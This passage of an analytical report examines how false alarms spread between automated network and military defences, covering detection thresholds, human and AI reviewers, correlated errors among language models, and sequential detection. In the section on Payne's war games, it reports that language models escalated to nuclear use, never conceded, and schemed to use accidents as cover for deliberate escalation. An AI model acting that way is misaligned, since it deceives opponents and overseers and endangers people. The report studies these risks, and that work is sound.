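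That is about 1.4 false alarms per 100,000 events, close to the one in 100,000 that Axelsson thought necessary in 2000. However, the simulation keeps perfect records of every system, which real companies seldom do. The system also found only 17% of attacks when they were of types Canale had not used to tune it. On one set of real logs, his detectors found the intruders within the daily limit only once.

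### Why a known threshold fails

The rule for a single defender takes the readings that an attack produces as given, but an intruder who knows the threshold can choose an attack that stays just below it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, work out how a defender should respond.

In the model, the defender faces an intruder who is either a spy or a spammer. Spies want the files on one server, while spammers mostly target another server and hit the file server only occasionally. The defender counts hits on the file server and calls the intruder a spy if the count reaches a threshold. In one numerical example, the intruder has seven chances to hit the file server, a spammer uses each with a probability of 10%, and one intruder in five is a spy. A spy gains 1 from each hit and loses 15 if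 caught.

If the threshold is always 5, the spy makes four hits without risk. A fixed threshold of 2 limits the spy to one hit, but the defender then wrongly accuses about 15% of spammers.

The defender does better by choosing the threshold at random. One more hit gains the spy 1, and it turns escape into capture only if the threshold equals the new count. If each threshold has a chance of 1/15, the expected loss from that hit is 15 × 1/15 = 1, which cancels the gain. In the example, the defender uses each threshold from 2 to 7 with a chance of 1/15 and makes no accusation the other 60% of the time. The spy's best net gain is still 1, the same as against a fixed threshold of 2, but the defender falsely accuses only about 1.2% of spammers.

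The spy randomises too. Over the range of thresholds in use, the spy chooses each count just often enough to satisfy

(chance that a spy makes this count) / (chance that a spammer does) = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss],

where p is the share of intruders who are spies. This is the single defender's rule with an equals sign. Every count in the range is now break-even evidence, so the defender has no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

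Randomising works here because the spy loses a lot if caught. If the spy lost only 2, it could use all seven chances, get caught, and still come out 5 ahead whatever the threshold. Many criminals are in roughly that position, because a defender who detects them can block a connection but cannot arrest anybody.

The defender also needs to know what the attacker wants. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to network defence and concluded that practitioners hardly use the results. Most of the models require information about the attacker's identity, aims and abilities that real defenders lack, and those for tuning detectors usually do not explain how to update the settings as conditions change.

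### Thresholds that follow the possible damage

A threshold can also vary on a schedule. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studies a water network in which an attack on the pressure sensors does more damage when people use more water. A lower threshold detects an attack sooner but raises more false alarms. The attacker knows the thresholds and starts at whatever hour will do the most damage.

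If the threshold has to stay the same all day, the best one detects an attack after six hours. The attacker starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and time wasted on false alarms brings the defender's total loss to about 182. If the threshold can change, the best plan makes the detector very slow to react until hour 11, very quick from hour 12 to hour 15, when demand is high, and fairly quick after that. The attacker's best option then does only 39 units of damage, and the defender's total loss falls by about a quarter, to 139. The defender gets this improvement even if the attacker knows the whole schedule.

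The size of the gain depends on the example, in which each change of threshold adds 10 units to the loss. If each change added 45 units or more, it would be best never to change the threshold. The detector is also poor. The published losses imply that, at the best fixed threshold, it raises a false alarm in about 43% of quiet hours, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

If two opponents both followed this advice, each would lower its threshold when it had most to lose. For rival states, this would often happen during the same crisis, when each side's alerts already look more threatening to the other.

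### A defender that expects the worst

Security engineers often prepare for the most capable attacker they can imagine. Galinkin and colleagues tested whether an automated defender that learns by trial and error should do the same. In their simulation, an attacker spreads ransomware through a network of 50 computers and wins by controlling more than 80% of them. The defender wins by removing the attacker or by lasting 500 turns. On each turn, the defender can scan the computers, strengthen some of them, or restore them to their original state. False alarms occur at random.

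The researchers trained one defender against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, and the other against an attacker that saw only the computers it had captured and those next to them. They tested both defenders 500 times against each kind of attacker. The defender trained against the better-informed attacker did worse on average, though each did relatively well against the kind it had trained with.

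The pessimistic defender also reacted more drastically. It never chose to do nothing, and 42% of its moves restored a computer, the action with the highest penalty, compared with 33% for the other defender. Galinkin and colleagues describe this as overreaction to false positives.

The pessimistic defender seems to have got stuck during training. It learned to lose by less rather than to win, and longer training made it worse. A better learning method might have found a cautious strategy that worked, so the experiment does not prove that planning for the worst is a mistake in general. For two opposing defenders, though, the drastic reactions matter as much as the score, because the other side may see some of them.

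### Watching from inside the other side's network

A state can watch an opponent's aircraft by radar from hundreds of kilometres away, but it may have to break into the would-be attackers' computers to see an attack on its networks coming. The political scientist Ben Buchanan described the resulting problem in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* as a version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

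Suppose A enters B's military network only to get warning of attacks B is planning. B's staff find the intruder and see that the same access could be used to copy files now and destroy them later. Good access can take months to build, so a state that wanted to be able to attack in a war would also have to break in during peacetime. B therefore cannot tell from the timing whether A wants warning or is preparing to strike. B then has reason to enter A's networks to find out, and A faces the same question about B.

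In the worked case, only A's alerts raise B's readings. In computer network defence, A's sensors also raise them, all the time, because the sensors are themselves intrusions. The usual advice to improve detection therefore has an added drawback, since every new sensor that improves A's evidence about B also gives B more evidence of hostility from A.

A second difficulty is that if B's defender removes intruders after a false alarm, A loses its view of B's plans just as B appears to be preparing for something. The sudden silence would alarm an officer who thought only a planned attack could explain it. It is much weaker evidence of a planned attack if A knows that B's software resets computers after every alarm.

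The dilemma need not be severe in practice. States have long spied on each other and usually treat a discovered intrusion as spying. The choice of target also provides some evidence of the intruder's intent. A foreign ministry's emails are useful to any intelligence service, while a water plant's controls are of little interest to anyone who does not mean to interfere with them. The dilemma is worst for networks valuable to both spies and attackers, such as those of a military command.

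### When software reacts outside its own network

Automatic reactions are already routine inside networks. Since 2020, a router at the Illinois centre has blocked the addresses that trigger some alarms, without human approval. Blocking an address is mild, and a rival might not notice it. An automatic reaction that intrudes on the supposed attacker's computers is far more provocative.

A rough calculation shows how much human approval can matter. Suppose A blames B for half of its alarms, and each counter-action sets off alarms on four of B's computers. If officers approve one counter-action in ten, the response rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2. If the software acts every time, it is 2. The loop gain is therefore 4 when both systems are automatic, compared with 0.04 when officers on both sides approve one counter-action in ten. These numbers are invented, but network defences do differ from the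 bombers in that one automated action can touch many machines, each of which may raise its own alarm.

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency, told *Wired* about a project of this kind called MonsterMind, which he said would detect incoming attacks and could strike back automatically. He worried that it might hit an innocent country, since attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. It is not publicly known whether the agency ever used the programme to strike back automatically.

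The Illinois break-in is an example of what worried him. After taking over the server, the intruder used it to scan at least 250 outside computers and try more than a thousand logins. A defender at the other end would have seen an attack from an American research centre that also runs government and military applications, and an automatic counter-attack would have hit that centre, which was itself a victim.

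Even rare cases of mistaken blame can cause trouble. Failed attacks alone account for roughly 6,500 to 36,000 of the Illinois centre's alarms each day. If a defender with that load wrongly blamed a rival state for one in 10,000 of them and reacted each time, the rival would have to interpret about five to 25 unexplained reactions a week. Besides weakening deterrence, imperfect attribution here adds directly to the chain of alarms.

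### Setting off alarms on purpose

A third party, Schelling's mischievous outsider, may want A to blame B. Computer networks make this easy to arrange, because the outsider can act from a distance and through machines in B's territory.

The outsider only has to cause the first alarm, and A and B then set off the rest themselves. It could also provoke both at once, so that each sees the other on alert and takes this as confirmation.

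Evasion and provocation call for different defences. A random threshold hinders a spy, who cannot tell how much activity is safe, but it does little to stop a provocateur, who wants to be noticed and can make enough noise to pass any threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch quiet intruders makes provocation even easier. A defender can resist provocation better by requiring separate evidence of who is responsible before it does anything a rival would notice. An alarm alone would then lead only to steps inside the defender's own network.

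### What a rise in attacks does to the threshold

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, on a larger scale, more persistently and at lower cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). When the agency's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents earlier that month, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

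If attacks grow faster than harmless activity, the base rate rises and the best threshold falls. The table applies the rule for a single defender to the worked case. The last column gives the response rate if both sides adopt the new threshold and each alert raises the other side's readings as before.

| Attacks per 1,000 occasions | Best threshold | Hit rate | False alarms per million occasions | Response rate g |
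|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 83% | 20,800 | 0.83 |
| 3.6 | 1.84 | 88% | 32,800 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 90% | 41,700 | 1.10 |

If attacks become about 3.6 times as common, two defenders who each follow the rule for a lone defender reach the point where their alerts sustain each other. This can happen without either becoming more hostile to the other, since criminals could be responsible for the entire rise.

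The table gives each defender a single threshold, but a defender could have separate thresholds for blocking an intruder and for blaming a state. If criminal attacks multiply and a rival's do not, any given alarm is more likely to be a real attack but less likely to be the rival's work. The defender should then block on less evidence and require more before it reacts to the rival.

Real security centres may not lower their thresholds. A team that can handle ten false alarms a day has to set its threshold by the amount of harmless activity, however common attacks become. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that when maintainers narrow a detection rule to silence false alarms, the exceptions accumulate and tend to stay. An exception that made sense when attacks were rare can remain after they become common. Analysts' habits may also lag. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, described in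 *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), people trained on alarms that were 12% real later caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than people trained on alarms that were 52% real.

Software that blocks attacks by itself is not limited by how many alarms an analyst can review in a day, so a wave of attacks gives organisations a strong reason to automate. In September 2026 NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautioned that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One obvious difference is that an attacker's program can try somewhere else when it fails, while a defender's program that blocks the wrong traffic cuts off the people it is meant to protect.

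### Has it happened between states?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of two states' automated network defences escalating against each other. Publicly known exchanges have moved at a human pace. In the spring of 2020, for example, officials quoted in the press linked Iran to an attack on Israeli water facilities, and Israel to the disruption of an Iranian port a few weeks later, which left time for people to choose the second target.

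The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber incidents between rival states in *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015) and found mostly low-level incidents and a good deal of restraint. This is some evidence against a high response rate, at least when officials decide how to respond, but weaker evidence about automated systems, which were less common in the years they studied. States also hide both their intrusions and their defences, so a short exchange between two programs could look to outsiders like a brief outage or go unnoticed.

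## Do AI analysis and human review reduce false alarms or spread them?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated in the American armed forces. The report wrongly described the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst who wrote it had relied on an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

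Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which four people familiar with the episode said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war".

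Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's findings about the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into the chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced the wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

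CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Officials may have caught it through a routine check or through one person's lucky suspicion, and the two have very different implications for whether the next error is caught. The other articles all draw on CNN's reporting, so they do not corroborate it.

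Public evidence also doesn't show whether China noticed the aircraft. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times two days after the story appeared, reported Chinese analysts' reactions but took the facts from CNN. China's military might not have told a newspaper even if it had noticed. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have had to interpret the seizure of its ship without knowing that it was based on a chatbot's mistake.

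The same thing might have happened without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the sources. That is plausible, but one case cannot show whether AI raises the error rate, because nobody outside the military knows how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

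### The reviewer as a second detector

A person who checks an automated alarm before anybody acts on it is a second detector. Suppose each side in the worked case adds a reviewer who approves 95% of the alarms that real attacks cause and 20% of the false ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the sensors', only a fifth of false alarms lead to an alert. The response rate g also falls to a fifth of its value, from 0.63 to 0.13, while the hit rate drops only from 77% to 73%.

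With reviewers this good, both sides could lower their thresholds to 1.77, a level at which alerts would sustain each other without review. Each side would then detect 85% of attacks, more than it did without a reviewer, and g would be only 0.21.

The benefit shrinks if reviewers have automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and to overlook problems it does not flag. In the last two rows of the table, reviewers approve a share of alarms without checking them and judge the rest as before.

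| Threshold | Review | Hit rate | Spontaneous false alerts per side, per million occasions | Response rate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | None | 77% | 11,700 | 0.63 |
| 2.27 | Independent | 73% | 2,300 | 0.13 |
| 1.77 | Independent | 85% | 7,700 | 0.21 |
| 1.77 | Half approved unchecked | 87% | 23,000 | 0.64 |
| 1.77 | 90% approved unchecked | 89% | 35,300 | 0.98 |

Designers who lower a threshold because they trust the reviewers therefore take a risk. If the reviewers come to approve 90% of alarms without checking them, each side has three times as many spontaneous false alerts as it had at the old threshold with no reviewer. If that share reaches about 92%, g rises above 1.

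Reviewers also have to recognise when the other side is reacting to their own side's actions. Suppose they reject 80% of the alarms that come from sensor noise but only 20% of those that come from real movements by the other side's aircraft. At a threshold of 1.77, g would then be 0.85, and by the formula each spontaneous false alert would lead to nearly seven alerts in total. A reviewer who is good at spotting glitches may do little to stop a chain, because the alarms after the first come from real movements. In 1983 General Perroots offered a different kind of judgement when he suggested that the Soviet alert was a response to NATO's own exercise.

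### Why reviewers stop checking

Some wartime evidence suggests that people defer to machines. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected bombing targets, even though the system was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. If reviewers approve every target, the strikes have the same error rate as the system.

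Keating calls the Chinese ship incident a textbook case of automation bias. The analyst seems to have trusted the chatbot too much, but CNN's sources did not explain the analyst's reasoning, and human review eventually stopped the operation. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the near miss happened under direct human supervision. Only some of that supervision worked, and the published facts give no reason to expect it to stop a similar operation next time.

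The report's format may have mattered more than the number of people who read it. If three readers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting an error, all three would miss it one time in eight. If they all saw only the same polished document, without the manifest or the chatbot's answer, the chance that all three would miss it could be close to one in two. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the output.

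Reviewers who rely on the same faulty data as the machine can't correct its errors. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to data that was probably out of date. Someone approving a target from the same old record would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Questions remain about the role of Maven, the military's AI command system, but its maker, Palantir, has since changed it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

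Repeated false alarms can instead lead reviewers to dismiss alarms without checking them. This lowers the response rate, but it also means missing many more attacks. If reviewers at a threshold of 2.27 reject half of all alarms at random, g falls from 0.63 to 0.31 and the hit rate falls from 77% to 38%. Raising the threshold to 2.77 would lower g just as much and still catch 59% of attacks, so a defender in this position would be better off with the higher threshold and no reviewer.

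### Five minutes on the Gettysburg

People can also raise false alarms themselves. On the night of 22 December 2024, Houthi rebels in Yemen attacked the strike group of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* with drones and cruise missiles. During the operation, the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, one of the carrier's escorts, mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Both aviators ejected and survived.

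The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet within about a minute. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet as a possible threat but did not fire.

The crew's two misidentifications were clearly not independent. If they had been, and the crew misidentified one friendly jet in a thousand, two in a row would be a one-in-a-million event. The same people were working under the same pressure with the same false picture of the sky, so asking them to confirm the second target would have added little. The Houthis had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months, which gave the crew a reason for a low threshold, but one that low is dangerous when friendly jets are flying nearby.

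The first clear warning came from a lawyer on the strike group's staff, who noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had treated as a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The strike group had a second detector with a better view, but the information did not reach anyone who would act on it in time. The Navy relieved the cruiser's commanding officer the following month.

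No chain of alarms followed, because the pilots knew their own side was firing at them. An opponent's pilots would have had good reason to shoot back.

### Can a second AI model do the reviewing?

If human reviewers are slow and tired, a military might use a second AI model to check the first. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on two large sets of multiple-choice answers.

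One set contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In the other set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

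Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone, including people. But a reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks is still a poor reviewer, whatever the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

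Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model given a wrong answer by another source is more likely to adopt it if the model already leaned towards that answer. An AI reviewer is therefore worst at catching the errors it shares with the model it reviews.

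People may be more useful than a second neural network for reviewing a network's output because they make different mistakes. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that specially constructed data can make a neural network misidentify an image with high confidence. The same image would often not fool a person, but it might fool a second network.

Shared errors matter even more if both opponents use similar models. In the worked case, two defenders with independent errors would both raise a spontaneous false alarm in about 140 of every million periods. If half of A's false alarms came from a misreading that B's model also made, the number would be about 5,900. Each side would then see the other go on alert just as its own system reported an attack, which would look like strong confirmation.

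That calculation probably overstates the danger, because the models in these tests all answered the same questions, while two militaries have different sensors and secret data. The calculation is most relevant to events both sides observe, such as a satellite failure or a convincing fake video.

### What happens when models run the crisis?

Researchers have also tested language models in the role of leaders deciding how to respond. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave models control of simulated nations and calculated an escalation score from their actions. Several models tended to escalate. The researchers also warned that human decision-makers might come to carry out a model's proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would leave the model making the decisions in practice.

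In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in crises ranging from a dispute over resources to fear of a first strike. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least this far.

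| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from minimal to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. There is no way to know how often the opponent would have escalated anyway, so this figure is not a response rate as the formula defines it.

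Payne also built accidents into the games, so they roughly test how models handle false alarms. The software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games and produced both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wide nuclear campaign in the other.

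Some of Payne's models looked for ways to profit from their own accidents, unlike a contrite player in the prisoner's dilemma. In several games, Claude noted that the opponent did not know about the accident and considered using it as cover for deliberate escalation. Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The time limits were tied to particular scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference, but testing only open-ended games would have made the model look far safer than it was.

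Matching a model against itself had no consistent effect. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so these results are little more than anecdotes.

The simulation can't show how often a real crisis would escalate. Payne gave the models characters to play, including a risk-tolerant leader, and every game ended with a winner, which may discourage concessions. The games had no advisers, allies or military staffs to object. All three models have since been superseded. Payne also reports that in a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in Payne's games were also making policy rather than judging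 whether a sensor reading was a missile.

### How well do models judge their own uncertainty?

Reviewers could concentrate on doubtful cases if models' confidence ratings were reliable. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it rates at 90% are true. A model that gives 99% to claims that are true 90% of the time overstates the odds elevenfold, at 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If both defenders in the worked case overstated every likelihood ratio by that factor, they would act as if their thresholds were 1.47 instead of 2.27, and g would rise from 0.63 to 1.32.

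Payne's games provide some evidence, because the models had to forecast each other's moves and rate their own abilities. Their forecasts were fairly good in open-ended games. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude was off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2 by 97 and Gemini by 149. But when the models underestimated an opponent, they were off by an average of between 135 and 179 points, and some of the worst misses came just before a nuclear attack.

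The models often described their weaknesses accurately but did not change their behaviour. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide a real strike, but predicted another threat anyway and lost when GPT-5.2 struck. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could recognise its own uncertainty but that this had not improved its predictions.

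An officer who reads a model's caveats should therefore not assume that its conclusion takes them into account. These were forecasts of an opponent's choices in a game, so calibration on radar or satellite data could be better or worse. A military would have to measure calibration on its own sensors, including on the rare and strange readings that cause false alarms, for which it has the least data.

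### Does AI give officers more time or less?

The case for AI in missile warning is that it could improve the first detector. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot patterns in the readings that indicate a broken sensor. A program that spots such faults might have helped in June 1980, when a failed chip filled the screens with impossible numbers.

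Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used properly, could also give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. The extra time might allow a second, independent reading.

But commanders may use the extra minutes to go on alert sooner rather than to check alarms, and an opponent who expects this has less time too. Slovic and Lin (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, October 2026) expect AI to make spirals faster. The main danger is that reviewers under time pressure would approve more alarms unchecked, which would move both sides down the reviewer table towards a g of 1.

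The disagreement is partly about which task the AI performs. Recognising a faulty sensor is a narrow task whose result can be checked. Agahi doubts that AI systems have enough political and military context, of the kind Petrov used in 1983, to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat. Horowitz and colleagues make a similar distinction for older, rule-based automation, which is reliable in predictable settings but often performs badly in unfamiliar ones. A war between nuclear powers would be highly unfamiliar.

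Banning AI from controlling nuclear launches would not solve the whole problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used elsewhere, including in conventional sensors and intelligence, could give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. The Chinese ship incident fits this concern because a chatbot with no connection to any nuclear weapon made a mistake that brought American forces close to a confrontation with a nuclear power.

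### The appeal of removing the reviewer

A state may also want less human review, because a threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and the general public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO countries came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

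Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis, when it could also doubt that the system was truly automatic. But the logic is sound and follows Schelling's work on commitment. There is also a precedent in the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, which would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. Perimeter still required a person to act, and its purpose was to guarantee retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a fully automatic version that a state uses to protect a conquest.

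The threat is credible because no reviewer can stop it, but this also means nobody can stop a false alarm. If such a system has a 1% chance each year of triggering by mistake, the chance of at least one accidental launch over 30 years is 26%. A reviewer who independently caught nine out of ten mistakes would cut that chance to 3%, but would also give the opponent a reason to doubt the threat.

Horowitz and colleagues expect states that fear a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept such risks. Those states also have the most to lose from missing an attack, so the rule for a single defender gives them a low threshold. The systems with the least human review could therefore raise the most false alarms.

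## How can opponents set thresholds so that false alarms die out?

The simplest remedy is for both sides to raise their thresholds, and they can use the formula for chains of alerts to estimate how far. In the worked case, the best threshold for a lone defender is 2.27. If two such defenders react to each other and count every false alarm in the resulting chains as a loss, the best common threshold is about 2.56. Moving to this higher threshold lowers the response rate g from 0.63 to 0.42 and each side's total loss per million occasions from about 54,000 to 42,000, but it also lowers the hit rate from 77% to 67%. Other measures can lower g while giving up fewer hits.

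### Look on weak evidence, act on strong evidence

A defender should set a separate threshold for each possible reaction, because the right threshold depends on how much harm that reaction would do if it were a mistake. Looking more closely at the data does little harm, and B cannot react to something it does not notice. Dispersing aircraft does more harm, including any caused by B's response.

Suppose each side takes a second, independent reading whenever the first one passes 1.5, and goes on alert only if the second passes 2.27.

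| Design, used by both sides | Hit rate | Spontaneous false alarms per side, per million occasions | Response rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, threshold 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 | 0.63 |
| One reading, threshold 2.56 | 67% | 5,200 | 0.42 |
| Private check above 1.5, alert if the second reading passes 2.27 | 72% | 780 | 0.33 |

The two-step design does better than the single threshold of 2.56 in every column, but it leads each side to make about 67,000 unnecessary checks per million occasions. The checks must also be quick and hard to detect, which rules out switching on a powerful radar or breaking into another of B's networks.

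American procedures in June 1980 linked private checks to visible actions. A duty officer called a conference mainly to tell everybody there was no threat, but under standing procedure the conference also put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on notice to fly, and it took off.

Companies that run AI models face a similar choice when a model turns out to be dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five reactions, from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. They want companies to decide in advance what will trigger each one and who may order it. They argue, in part, that a company will act sooner if it has mild options. The same is true of a military, if its mild options do not alarm the opponent.

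### Attacks kept just below the threshold

If a defender acts visibly only when suspicion passes a high threshold, an opponent who knows that threshold can keep each hostile act just below it and take a little more every time.

Keeping the threshold secret helps against an opponent that has few chances to test it. An intruder who can probe a network freely and see each reaction will soon find it. If the threshold lies between 0 and 4 and there is no noise, six probes are enough to locate it to within 0.1. But these probes reveal only the threshold for visible action, not the private one above which A may already be recording the intruder's methods and repairing the weakness.

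Randomising the threshold works if the attacker would lose a lot by being caught, as the spy would in the intruder game, but it is of little use against criminals who can try again.

Better protection for A's forces works better against a disarming first strike than secrecy or randomness. If A hides or hardens its forces so that a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 100 times, its best threshold rises to 3.03. If B does the same, g falls to 0.18. Each side would then detect only about half of attacks, but its losses from misses would drop from about 23,200 to 5,100 per million occasions. B would also have less to gain from attacking.

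### How much does waiting cost?

A defender that examines each reading separately throws away information. If an attacker raises A's average reading by only 1 standard deviation, a single reading will rarely stand out, but the readings will gradually add up to strong evidence.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test for such evidence. It adds up the evidence one reading at a time and stops when the total reaches an upper limit ("attack") or a lower one ("no attack"). If the readings are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average, whether or not an attack is under way (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

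Wald's test assumes that an attack is either under way from the start or absent throughout, whereas a defender has to detect one that could begin at any moment. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a method for this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. After each reading x, the defender updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln[a(x) / q(x)])

where a(x) / q(x) is the likelihood ratio from the rule for a single defender. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed limit. If d′ is 1, each reading adds x − 0.5. The total therefore tends to fall by 0.5 per reading in quiet and rise by 0.5 during an attack. Because it can't go below zero, a long quiet period does not build up a credit that would hide a later attack.

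Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, judged such methods in 1971 by their worst average delay, taken over every possible starting time and every possible run of earlier readings. He proved that Page's method comes as close as possible to the shortest delay when false alarms are very rare. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the approximate delay as

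ln(average number of readings between false alarms) / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that each reading provides during an attack. For two normal distributions with the same spread, D is d′² / 2.

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so a defender can make false alarms much rarer by waiting a little longer. With a d′ of 1, D is 0.5, and a defender that accepts one false alarm in every thousand readings detects an attack after about 14 readings. One that accepts a false alarm only every million readings needs about 28. Cutting false alarms a thousandfold therefore takes ln(1,000) / 0.5, or about 14, more readings. With a d′ of 3, it would take only one or two more.

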